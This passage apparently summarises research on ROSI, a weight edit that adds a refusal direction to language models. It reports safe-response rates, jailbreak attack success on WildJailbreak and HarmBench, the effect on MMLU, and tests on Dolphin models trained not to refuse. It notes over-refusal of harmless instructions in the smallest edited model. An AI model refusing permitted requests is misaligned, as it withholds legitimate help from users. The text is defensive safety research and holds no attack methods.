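They tested nine aligned models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 550 harmful instructions. The share of safe responses rose in all nine, for instance from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi 6B and from 98.2% to 99.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success on WildJailbreak also fell, from 90.7% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any model. The main drawback was over-refusal in the smallest models. Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 98.6% of harmless instructions before the edit and 91.4% after.

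Abu Shairah and colleagues also applied ROSI to four Dolphin models, whose developers had trained them not to refuse. These models refuse so little that comparing harmful and harmless prompts may not give a usable refusal direction. The researchers therefore computed the direction with a system prompt that told the model to reject harmful requests, then removed the prompt for testing. Safe responses rose from 50.0% to 86.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen version and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version.

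The edited Llama version is less safe than the 100% suggests, because it still complied with 47.2% of HarmBench requests, down from 54.7%. When the researchers computed the direction without the system prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. The same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts can evidently give a direction that doesn't cause refusals if the model wasn't refusing when the researchers recorded its hidden states.

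ROSI computes its direction at one layer but edits all of them, so its success can't show which layers matter. It also doesn't show that the edited matrices are the ones that normally produce refusals. ROSI edits the output matrices of the attention blocks and MLPs, but not the value matrices, which stand out in dense models when measured by ESI. Restricting the edit to a few layers at a time would show where added refusal signals work best, but the unedited model may produce its own signals in different layers.
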